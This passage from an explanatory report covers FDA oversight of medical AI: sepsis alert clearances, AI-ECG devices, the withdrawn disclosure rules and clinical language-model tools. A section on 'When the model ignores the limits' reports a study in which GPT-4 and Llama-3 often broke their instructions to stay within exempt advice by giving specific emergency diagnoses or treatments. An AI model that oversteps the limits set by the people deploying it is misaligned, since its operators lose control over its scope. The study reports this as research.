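The De Novo order created a new type of device, software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. The FDA (2024) attached seven special controls, which apply to every later product of this type:

- Clinical tests on representative patients, separate from the training data, with clinically justified goals and results for subgroups and sites
- Laboratory tests of how errors and gaps in the inputs change the output
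- Software testing and a hazard analysis
- A study of whether users understand the result
- A display that gives users the information they need to interpret the output
- Labelling that describes the development data, the validation results and the situations in which the device may perform poorly, and warns against relying on it alone
- A plan to monitor performance after launch, find the causes of any change and tell users how well the device currently performs

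The last control goes further than those for stroke alerts or eye screening. It suits software that reads hospital records, because a change in laboratory codes or treatment habits can make the inputs unreliable even if the model hasn't changed, much as a changed drug code stopped the amiodarone reminder in Boston. The controls don't require a prospective study or proof that patients benefit.

### The Bayesian Health clearance

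Bayesian Health used ImmunoScore as its predicate. ImmunoScore gives one result for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, while Bayesian Health's device monitors every adult patient continuously. The FDA accepted that both help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis and that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The 510(k) review took 420 days, nearly three months longer than the review that created the device type.

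The company tested its device on 7,732 hospital stays by 7,298 patients at four hospitals. A program first picked out stays with no sign of infection or organ failure, and physicians judged the rest. They found 233 cases of sepsis, a prevalence of 3.0%. The device flagged 185 of them, a sensitivity of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It did not flag 6,715 of the other 7,499 stays, a specificity of 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%).

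The company had set a goal in advance that the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity would both be above 80%. The device met this goal for specificity but not for sensitivity, which was itself estimated at below 80%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, citing the totality of its performance, including how often individual flags were right. Of 1,895 flags, 221 came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, a positive predictive value of 11.7%. Counted by patient stay, at most about 19% of the alarms were correct.

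These values look much worse than ImmunoScore's, but the difference in prevalence explains why the FDA could treat the devices as equivalent. With ImmunoScore's sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 66%, only about 7% of alarms would be correct in a population where 3% have sepsis, so Bayesian Health's device does better than its predicate probably would on the same patients. It is harder to explain why the company had to set a goal if the device could be cleared without meeting it. A sensitivity of 79.4% is not obviously unsafe when 80% is acceptable, but the public summary doesn't show which other results made up for the shortfall.

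The test also doesn't show whether the flags come early enough. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, apparently either before or after. The device's inputs include medication and orders for consultations, which may reflect a doctor's suspicion, as they did in Epic's first model. The public summary gives no accuracy figure for flags that came before doctors had acted. Bayesian Health (2026) describes the product as the first cleared system to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. This is accurate in the sense that the device can be used on patients before a doctor suspects sepsis, but the clearance study does not show how often it flags sepsis before a doctor does.

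### The TREWS mortality study

The company's strongest evidence about patients is a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* by Adams and colleagues, which covered 764,707 patient encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis, at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital if clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats the figure, and Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial.

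The study was not randomized, however. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert was answered late or not at all. Both groups had TREWS, and they may have differed in ways that affect survival regardless of the software.

Patients whose alerts are answered promptly can have lower mortality even if the alerts have no effect. Suppose a well-staffed ward has 1,000 patients with sepsis. Its staff answer 80% of alerts promptly, and 10% of patients die whether or not their alerts are answered promptly. An overstretched ward also has 1,000 patients with sepsis, but its staff answer only 40% of alerts promptly, and 16% of patients die, again regardless of the response. Across both wards, 144 of the 1,200 patients with a prompt answer die (12%), compared with 116 of the other 800 (14.5%), so mortality is 17% lower with a prompt answer.

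The researchers adjusted for the patients' condition, which removes some of these differences, but medical records rarely show how busy a nurse was. Doctors may also confirm alerts faster when the symptoms are typical, and typical cases may be easier to treat. But staff may also respond soonest to the sickest patients, which would bias the result the other way and hide part of a real benefit. Random assignment would spread busy wards and unusual patients evenly between the groups, along with differences that nobody recorded. Hospitals could switch on the software in random order, as the stroke centres in Houston did.

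Even if answering alerts promptly saves lives, the study does not show how many patients would have received prompt treatment without the software. It also does not cover patients who received antibiotics because of a false alarm. The result makes a benefit plausible and justifies a randomised trial. The FDA's clearance summary does not mention the study.

TREWS offers a rare chance to compare machine learning with the rule it replaced. At one hospital, it replaced an alert that appeared whenever a patient had two general signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses there, and all who compared the two preferred TREWS. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while fewer than 20% of patients flagged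 by similar rules at other hospitals had it. This comparison is rough because the hospital had no records of its old alerts and the developers had an interest in the result (the company's founder co-wrote the interview study). A clinician's confirmation is also a looser standard than the one in the FDA study, where 11.7% of flags were correct.

### Why an unreviewed model could stay in use

The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices because they do not meet the criteria for the 2016 exemption. They warn of one specific, urgent danger, and a doctor who must act within hours has little time to review the basis for the warning. The January 2026 enforcement policy for single risk scores does not cover them either, since it applies only to software whose basis a doctor has time to review. The old rule that looks for two signs of inflammation would be a device for the same reasons.

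MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using other sepsis tools without FDA review when the agency authorised ImmunoScore. Epic's model was four years old when the final guidance of 2022 made the FDA's position clear. To enforce that position, the FDA would have had to act against Epic, and industry lawyers were already arguing that the agency had gone beyond the law. The FDA had also long chosen not to enforce device rules for electronic health records, and Epic supplied its model as part of its health record software.

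Hospitals have even more freedom to use models they build themselves. They used TREWS from 2017, nine years before the clearance, and by 2022 it had covered hundreds of thousands of patients. As with the amiodarone reminder, the FDA was unlikely to treat a hospital as the manufacturer. Epic's second version is partly vendor-supplied and partly hospital-built. Epic chooses the inputs and structure, but at Mass General Brigham, hospital staff matched the inputs to local data and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. Hundreds of hospitals may therefore be running different models, whereas ImmunoScore is the same everywhere. In principle, a predetermined change control plan could cover local training, but according to the FDA database, Bayesian Health's clearance includes no such plan.

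A company that sells such software may still want clearance. Bayesian Health expected clearance to help its product qualify for an additional Medicare payment for new technology, starting in October 2026. Epic, whose customers already have its record system, has less to gain from a review that could last more than a year.

Independent researchers have tested the second version of Epic's unreviewed system on more than 425,000 stays and visits, while the FDA relied on company studies of 698 patients and 7,732 stays for the two products it reviewed. But the makers of the reviewed products had to test them before sale against physicians' judgement of each doubtful case, and must keep measuring their performance. Independent researchers tested Epic's first version after hundreds of hospitals had begun using it, and the weakness they found had been there from the start.

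### Disclosure instead of review

For a short time, federal rules required some vendors to give hospitals part of this information without FDA review. ONC, which certifies health record software, adopted a rule in 2023 that applied to predictive tools from January 2025. Vendors that supplied such a tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had developed and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

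The rule set no minimum accuracy, and nobody had to approve a tool before a hospital started using it. It applied only to tools that came with certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it did not require a hospital to document a model its own staff had built. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

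Such a label could have helped hospitals judge Epic's first version. A data scientist who learned that the model used antibiotics as an input and billing codes to define sepsis might have predicted the Michigan results. Bedside staff would probably have used the label less. None of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed fully understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, like the old rule. They didn't think understanding the reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions. But one emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether they resembled the physician's own. Such a label would have answered the first question.

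In December 2025, eleven months after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed to drop it. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason is weak, because eleven months is too little time to find out whether the disclosures changed which tools hospitals bought or how they used them.

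ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification requirements but removed 14, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the result as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removed the AI disclosure requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It also removed the duty to manage risks. Most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

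Prenosis and Bayesian Health must still describe their data and validation results in their labelling, because the FDA's special controls require it. Epic will be able to decide what to tell the hospitals that use its model. Those hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts, or test the model on their own patients as Mass General Brigham did, but testing requires data scientists, and many smaller hospitals have none.

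## Reading heart disease from ECGs without an explanation

A doctor who uses ImmunoScore can see which measurements raised a patient's sepsis score. Software from Anumana, a Massachusetts company, looks for a weak heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, but according to FDA (2025) its only possible outputs are "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" and "Error". LVEF, or left ventricular ejection fraction, is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the software counts 40% or less as low.

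Computers have read ECGs for decades, mostly with handwritten rules. One traditional rule for thickened heart muscle, the Sokolow-Lyon criterion, is positive if the depth of one wave plus the height of another reaches 35 millimetres, which a doctor can check with a ruler. According to Innolitics' *Cardiology AI*, 48 of 97 cleared cardiovascular AI devices apply machine learning to ECGs, and many of them use a neural network to do what the rules did. Software like Anumana's does something new by assessing how well a heart pumps. Cardiologists had no good rule for this because they can't reliably tell it from an ECG.

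### Learning from a second test

Doctors normally measure the ejection fraction with an ultrasound scan of the heart, which needs an expensive machine and a trained operator. An ECG takes a few minutes in any clinic. Developers therefore look for patients who have had both tests and train a network to predict the ultrasound result from the ECG.

FDA (2023) describes how Anumana did this with data from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients who had an ECG and an ultrasound within two weeks of each other. Of these patients, 11% had a low ejection fraction. The company used half of the patients for training and 20% for tuning, and set the rest aside for a first test. The software reads ten seconds of a standard 12-lead ECG, which records the heart's signal from 12 angles. At 500 readings a second, that makes 60,000 numbers, which the network processes without anyone specifying which waves matter.

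The radiologists who labelled X-rays for the collapsed-lung network could label only what they saw. Here the label comes from a different test, so the network can learn signs that no cardiologist has described. There is some evidence that it does. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people with a positive result from the ECG software but a normal ultrasound were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. Some of the software's false alarms may therefore be early warnings. The labels are also imperfect, because ejection fraction measurements vary between machines and operators, and a heart can change between the two tests.

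### What the companies gave the FDA

On 3 August 2023, before it cleared Anumana's software, the FDA granted a De Novo request from Viz.ai, the maker of the stroke software ContaCT, for a program that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Anumana named that program as its predicate and obtained clearance eight weeks later, 23 days after the FDA received its application. The figures for Viz.ai's product come from FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*.

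| | Viz HCM | Anumana's software |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Thickened heart muscle | Ejection fraction of 40% or less |
| Patients in the development data | 301,106 | 93,722 |
| Test set | 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals | 13,960 ECGs from four health systems |
| Reference standard | A cardiologist's review of the patient's chart and any heart images | Ultrasound within 30 days after the ECG |
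| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Positive results that are correct | 13.7%, if one person in 500 has the disease | 30.5%, with 7.9% affected |

Viz HCM misses almost a third of patients with the disease. The FDA wrote in its benefit-risk assessment that the specificity was "sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives", but specificity has no bearing on missed cases. A better argument, as with ContaCT, is that patients the software misses still get normal care.

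The reference standard for Viz HCM was weaker than it would have been if every patient had had an ultrasound. One cardiologist judged each case, and a second checked 60 of them. Patients without heart images counted as healthy if their charts did not mention the disease, although the software is meant to find people whose doctors have missed it. The cardiologists also applied the Sokolow-Lyon criterion or a similar one. Doctors normally calculate these from the ECG, so the reference standard may not have been fully independent of the trace that the software read.

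Anumana's study used ultrasound for everyone, and the software's sensitivity and specificity both beat a goal of 80% set in advance. But the software rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs in its quality checks. According to Bollmann and colleagues, sensitivity falls to 76.5% if patients with rejected ECGs are counted. The study also included only people whose doctors had ordered an ultrasound. If 2% of patients in a general clinic had a low ejection fraction, then with the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one in ten positive results would be correct.

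### Results by subgroup

Viz.ai's file reports accuracy by hospital, sex, age group and race. Sensitivity was 75.0% in men and 61.2% in women. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, although it becomes more likely when many subgroups are compared. Sensitivity was 73.9% at one Boston teaching hospital and 57.5% at the hospital in Salem. The test included only 31 Black patients with the disease, of whom the software found 20, so the true sensitivity for Black patients could be between about 47% and 79%.

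A doctor can learn from these numbers that a negative result means less for a woman than for a man, which an explanation of one result would not show. Anumana's public file is less helpful. It reports only that differences by sex, race and hospital were "not statistically significant", without the figures. It does state that sensitivity was lower in younger patients and accuracy was worst in underweight ones.

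The intended patients for Anumana's software include people with chronic atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Bollmann and colleagues report that published ECG models do worse in such patients. In one German test, an existing model had an AUC of 0.815 for them and 0.878 overall. Anumana found no significant difference between patients with and without conduction disorders, a group of electrical faults in the heart, but the file has no separate result for atrial fibrillation.

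### What stands in for an explanation

The De Novo grant created a Class II device type called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software. The formal order came three years later, and the FDA's news page, *CDRH New*, lists the Federal Register notice under 10 September 2026. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, explains that the order took effect on 11 September but that the classification had applied since August 2023. The order therefore changed little for companies. Innolitics' *QYE · Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* already lists five cleared products that look for a low ejection fraction.

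The special controls in Viz.ai's file cover most of what a doctor might want to know about the software, with one exception.

| A doctor's question | What the special controls require |
|---|---|
| How often is it right? | A test on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data |
| Does it work for patients like mine? | Results by site, demographic group and type of ECG machine, and a list of groups in which it may do badly |
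| Whose data did the network learn from? | A summary of the training and test patients |
| What should I do with the result? | Guidance on follow-up tests, and a warning not to rule out disease because the software found nothing |
| Why did it flag this patient? | Nothing |

The controls do require a description of how the algorithm works, but not the reason for a particular result. To avoid FDA review altogether, a company has to let the doctor check the basis for each recommendation. If it goes through review, it can keep the basis hidden or not know it, because the FDA has examined the test results instead.

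How well this works depends on how strictly the agency applies the controls. Viz.ai's three "geographically diverse" sites were two hospitals in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. Its labelling gives the race of the test patients, but for the training patients it gives only their countries (the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil). All 16 participants in the study of whether users might misread the result understood that the flag was not a diagnosis, but they were cardiologists, who probably need the software less than family doctors do. The FDA accepted this because it reasoned that other doctors would be more inclined to refer the patient, which is the purpose of the flag.

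The FDA also relies on testing instead of explanation when the software changes. In July 2025 it cleared a new version of Anumana's software, along with a predetermined change control plan. Under the plan, each later version must do at least as well as its predecessor on sensitivity and specificity, in a test set with at least 20% new data. For at least one of the two measures, it must also improve either the estimate or the lower end of the confidence interval. The second option is weak, because a larger test set usually narrows the interval, which raises its lower end even if the software is no better.

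### Trials in ordinary clinics

Doctors have used this kind of software in randomised trials, which is rare for medical AI. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 adult patients, to work with or without the results of a deep-learning ECG program. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams had the results and 1.6% of the others.

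The software flagged 6% of patients. Among those, 49.6% had an ultrasound if their team saw the flag, compared with 38.1% if it did not. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email suggesting an ultrasound, and a report with a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Those who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason got another email, so the trial tested the reminders as well as the software. Many doctors acted without knowing what in the trace had caused the flag, but about half of the patients whose teams saw the flag had no ultrasound, and the trial can't show whether an explanation would have persuaded their doctors.

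*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial at a hospital in Taiwan, with 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Doctors who could see the alerts made new diagnoses in 1.5% of their patients, compared with 1.1% for doctors who could not. The alerts did not lead to more scans. Among flagged patients, 231 of 629 had an ultrasound when doctors saw the alert, compared with 248 of 583 when they didn't. But 34.2% of the scans in the alert group found a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the other group. Doctors who saw alerts consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

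In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026), Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues pooled both trials with a smaller one in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. The software raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The certainty of this result is rated high in the review's text but low in its table. The low rating is more convincing because the doctors knew which patients had AI results, the trials defined and timed the diagnosis differently, and in Nigeria every woman in the AI group had an ultrasound regardless of her AI result.

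None of this shows that patients live longer or stay out of hospital. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the other group died within 30 days, too short a time for heart failure drugs to make much difference. Earlier treatment of a weak heart helps, so a benefit is plausible. Medicare already pays for the test. Hospitals receive about $136 for each AI-assisted ECG assessment in 2026, according to Hodson (2026) in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*. That is nearly three times the rate for an autonomous eye examination.

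### What the FDA asks of developers

The special controls for heart software are consistent with the FDA's general documents, in which the agency asks for disclosure about a model far more than for reasons behind its outputs. In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten principles. Most concern data and testing, such as keeping test data independent of training data. One mentions whether people can interpret a model's outputs, but as part of judging how well the doctor and the software perform together.

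In June 2024, the same regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A device can therefore be transparent even if nobody can explain its individual results.

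In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and took comments on it until April. The draft recommends that applicants describe the model, the data behind it, its performance in subgroups and their plans for monitoring it. It also includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary of these facts for users.

### What companies disclose

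Audits suggest that voluntary principles have had a modest effect on public disclosure. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the FDA's public summaries of 1,012 devices, giving one point for each of 17 facts reported, such as the source of the training data or the model's sensitivity. The average score was 3.3. Devices reviewed after the 2021 principles scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, similar to what Windecker and colleagues had found, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

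Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* that the summaries for 55.8% of 1,016 devices included algorithmic details beyond generic terms. That figure makes disclosure look better than it was, because a summary qualified just by mentioning machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks. Another 28.6% used only basic AI terms, and 15.6% had no AI-specific detail.

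Hospitals may learn more from a product's labelling than the public does from the summary, so these audits probably understate what buyers know. But a maker's disclosures don't replace independent testing. Bollmann and colleagues describe a team that wanted to compare published ECG models for weak hearts on its own patients but could obtain only four of 51. Those four had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.93 on 1,203 people whose hearts had been measured by magnetic resonance imaging.

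### Should the model be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that disclosure and testing are not enough. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and adding a second method to explain it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. It must therefore sometimes be wrong about what the model did, and the user can't tell when. Rudin recommends models that people can read, and holds that they are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or a blood test result.

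This argument is strong for sepsis software, whose inputs are mostly of that kind. It also suits treatment decisions for which doctors already have written criteria. Atman Health is developing software to adjust heart failure drugs, and *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the company chose an engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria so that a cardiologist or regulator could examine each decision. The argument is harder to apply to an ECG, because its 60,000 voltages mean nothing individually and there were no rules for turning them into an ejection fraction.

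Researchers have tried to recover such rules from trained networks. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the trace contributed to the output, and they consistently highlight the waves produced when the main chambers contract and recover. Bollmann and colleagues describe a team led by Katsushika that extracted six recognisable signs of a weak heart, including low voltage and a delay in the electrical signal passing through the muscle. After cardiologists studied these signs, their accuracy in reading ECGs rose from 62.9% to 73.9%. Practice may account for some of the gain, but this is still a good use for explanations because doctors can test a proposed sign on new patients before relying on it.

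Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that relying on an explanation for one patient at the bedside is risky. A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a network's output but not why, and doctors tend to assume that the network used the features they would have used. Some methods also produce convincing maps for untrained networks, so a plausible map does not prove that the network learned anything. The paper concludes that thorough testing is a better safeguard, and that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults.

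Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends opaque models by comparing them with drugs. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On his view, reliable evidence that a treatment works justifies its use. The comparison sets a high standard, because the evidence for a modern drug usually comes from randomised trials that measure patients' health. Hardly any authorised AI device has such evidence, and even the ECG trials measured diagnoses rather than health.

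The dispute over explanations matters less when the software flags an ECG, because the doctor can order an ultrasound to check the result. Nothing prompts a doctor to check a negative result, and a heat map of a normal-looking trace would hardly help. The best protection for a woman whose HCM the software misses is a doctor who knows that Viz HCM finds only about 61% of cases in women.

### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

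One argument for explanations is that doctors will reject AI advice if they see that the reason for it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases included the output of an ordinary AI model. Others included the output of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

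| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the ordinary one. Heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so they may have made no difference. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and with a real patient they might have looked more carefully or had less time to look.

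Changing the kind of explanation can make doctors more willing to follow the software, whether it is right or wrong. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the patient's image, and others saw comparisons with typical cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked image and 85.3% with the comparisons. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

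A readable model of the sort Rudin recommends might do better, but there is little evidence so far. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. A model made its own estimates by comparing each image with stored examples, which it could show to the user. The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the examples. The second improvement could be due to chance, and some of the ten did worse with the examples than without them.

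None of these three experiments used ECGs, and all of them tested people who were new to the software. A cardiologist who has followed up hundreds of flags with ultrasound will have a fair idea of how often they are right, and may learn to recognise the ECGs that the network gets wrong. A family doctor who sees a few flags a year won't have that experience, and Anumana's software is meant for primary care as well as cardiologists.

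## Language models that advise doctors

Software that flags an ECG can't answer a doctor's questions about what to do next. Many doctors now ask a language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenEvidence, a company founded in 2022, offers a service for clinicians. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer the same questions, and AI companies also sell chatbots to health systems.

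### From question to cited answer

A doctor might ask a chatbot which antibiotics to consider for a 70-year-old woman who has a bladder infection and takes warfarin. If the chatbot doesn't search, it answers from its weights alone, and any study it cites may not exist. OpenEvidence works as a search service for medical journals (Stenlund, 2026, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*). Companies keep parts of their designs secret, but such services generally work the same way.

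The software first compares the question with an index of articles, guidelines and drug labels. It turns the question and each stored passage into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It gives the language model the question, perhaps ten passages whose lists are most similar to the question's, and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time and marks which passage supports each statement. The doctor might see nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin listed as options, and a warning that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect, with links to the sources.

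The drug-pair table could only warn the doctor, and only after the doctor had ordered the wrong antibiotic. But a language model, unlike the table, may answer the same question differently on different days. The search can also miss the best study, and the model can misstate a passage that the search found.

### How many doctors use them

A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians had asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary on the Swiss site iamedicale, monthly users rose from 355 to more than 703,000, and 90% of users return from one month to the next. AI eye examinations, by contrast, are still rare.

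Treatment accounted for 33.1% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company. The study measured use but did not check whether the answers were right.

Stenlund reports that two-thirds of US doctors use OpenEvidence. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* gives summaries of research and standards of care as the most common use of AI. OpenEvidence may soon be harder to avoid, because it now offers hospitals free system-wide deployments linked to their electronic records, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

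### One answer and the four tests

Makers of these tools have two main legal arguments for selling them without FDA review. The maker of a general chatbot can say that it sells an all-purpose assistant with no medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. The all-purpose argument is weaker for a version sold to hospitals for clinical work, because the marketing helps to show what the product is for. The maker of a service for doctors can instead rely on the 2016 exemption for decision support, which has four tests.

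The antibiotic answer fits the exemption criteria well. The doctor typed words, so the software analysed no image or signal. It used the patient's age, diagnosis and medication, and drew on journals and drug labels. It offered the doctor several options, with links to the evidence, and nobody had to act within minutes. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software matches a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications on related topics, which is close to what OpenEvidence does.

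Small changes to the question or the answer can alter the result.

| Change | Tests it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor uploads a CT scan | Signal | Device |
| The doctor pastes in the radiologist's written report instead | None | Not a device |
| The tool assesses a patient's mental health from the sound of a recorded voice | Probably signal and information | Probably a device |
| The tool names one antibiotic, the only appropriate choice, and there is no urgency | Recommendation | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
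| The tool tells an emergency doctor which drug to give at once for suspected sepsis | Recommendation, review | Device |
| The patient asks the question and gets the same answer | Recommendation | Device |

A phone photograph of a rash also counts as a medical image, even if the patient took it for another reason, because the software analyses it for a medical purpose. The text in the last row is unchanged. An answer that is exempt when shown to a doctor is a device function when shown to a patient, although other FDA policies spare some low-risk software for patients.

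General chatbots may have trouble passing the information test. In one of the FDA's examples, software drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings. The agency doesn't enforce device rules against this software, but would if nobody could verify that the information it used came from accepted sources. A chatbot that answers from its weights draws on whatever text its developer collected, including web pages of varying quality. A service that searches a library of journals is in a better position, but its language model has usually also learned from general text, and the guidance doesn't address how much that matters.

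Conventional decision support does one thing, so its maker can work through the tests once. A language model takes every question through one text box, so the same product might answer the antibiotic question and then an urgent question about sepsis. A maker can block image uploads and admit only licensed clinicians, but it is much harder to stop a doctor from typing an urgent question, or the model from answering it.

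### When the model ignores the limits

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions could keep a model within the exemption. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria for exempt software, then described patients to them. Both models stayed within the criteria on preventive care. In emergencies, both often went beyond the criteria by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment for a problem that needed immediate action.

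The researchers used the FDA's 2022 interpretation, which was stricter about single recommendations. Some answers that broke the rules then might now fall under the 2026 enforcement policy, but advice on emergencies would not. Both models are old, and newer ones follow instructions better. Still, the study shows that a company can't assume a written instruction works. It would have to test the whole product, including any filter that checks answers before the doctor sees them.

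Such answers do not automatically make a product a device, because its legal status depends on what the maker intends. An instruction telling the model not to advise on emergencies is some evidence of that intent, but it would count for less if the company knew that the instruction often failed and advertised the product to emergency departments anyway.

In an emergency, a refusal could also be worse for the patient than a good answer, because a doctor alone at night with an unfamiliar poisoning may have no better source to consult. The exemption gives the maker a reason to withhold help in this case, unless it is prepared to seek authorisation.

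### Do citations reveal the basis?

The FDA accepts that software built on a language model can pass the review test. If the agency doubts that a professional can check the basis for a product's advice, it may ask the company for tests with users, but it does not specify what those tests should show.

Nobody can trace how a language model's billions of weights turn a question into an answer. But if the software cites a drug label for a statement about warfarin, the doctor can check whether the label supports the statement without knowing how the model produced it. In this respect, a cited answer is easier to check than a flag on an ECG, which has no source to look up.

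Citations are less useful for finding what an answer leaves out. A doctor who reads all four cited studies still won't learn from them about a fifth that found the opposite. The FDA's exempt chemotherapy program has to explain how it selected its studies and on what basis it ranked the drugs. A language model can generate an explanation of its ranking, but that explanation may not reflect what produced the ranking. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the quality of the cited literature using GRADE, a common framework for judging medical evidence. The feature helps a doctor weigh the cited studies but doesn't help find missing ones.

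The editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. A trial in otherwise healthy women of 40 may have little relevance to a woman of 70 with failing kidneys. A specialist would probably notice, but a large share of the questions come from doctors working outside their own field, who are the least able to see when the model cites a real source for a wrong conclusion.

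A citation lets a doctor check at least those statements that one source can settle, such as a dose or a drug interaction. Citations help less with a judgement that involves several illnesses, because no single study contains the answer.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

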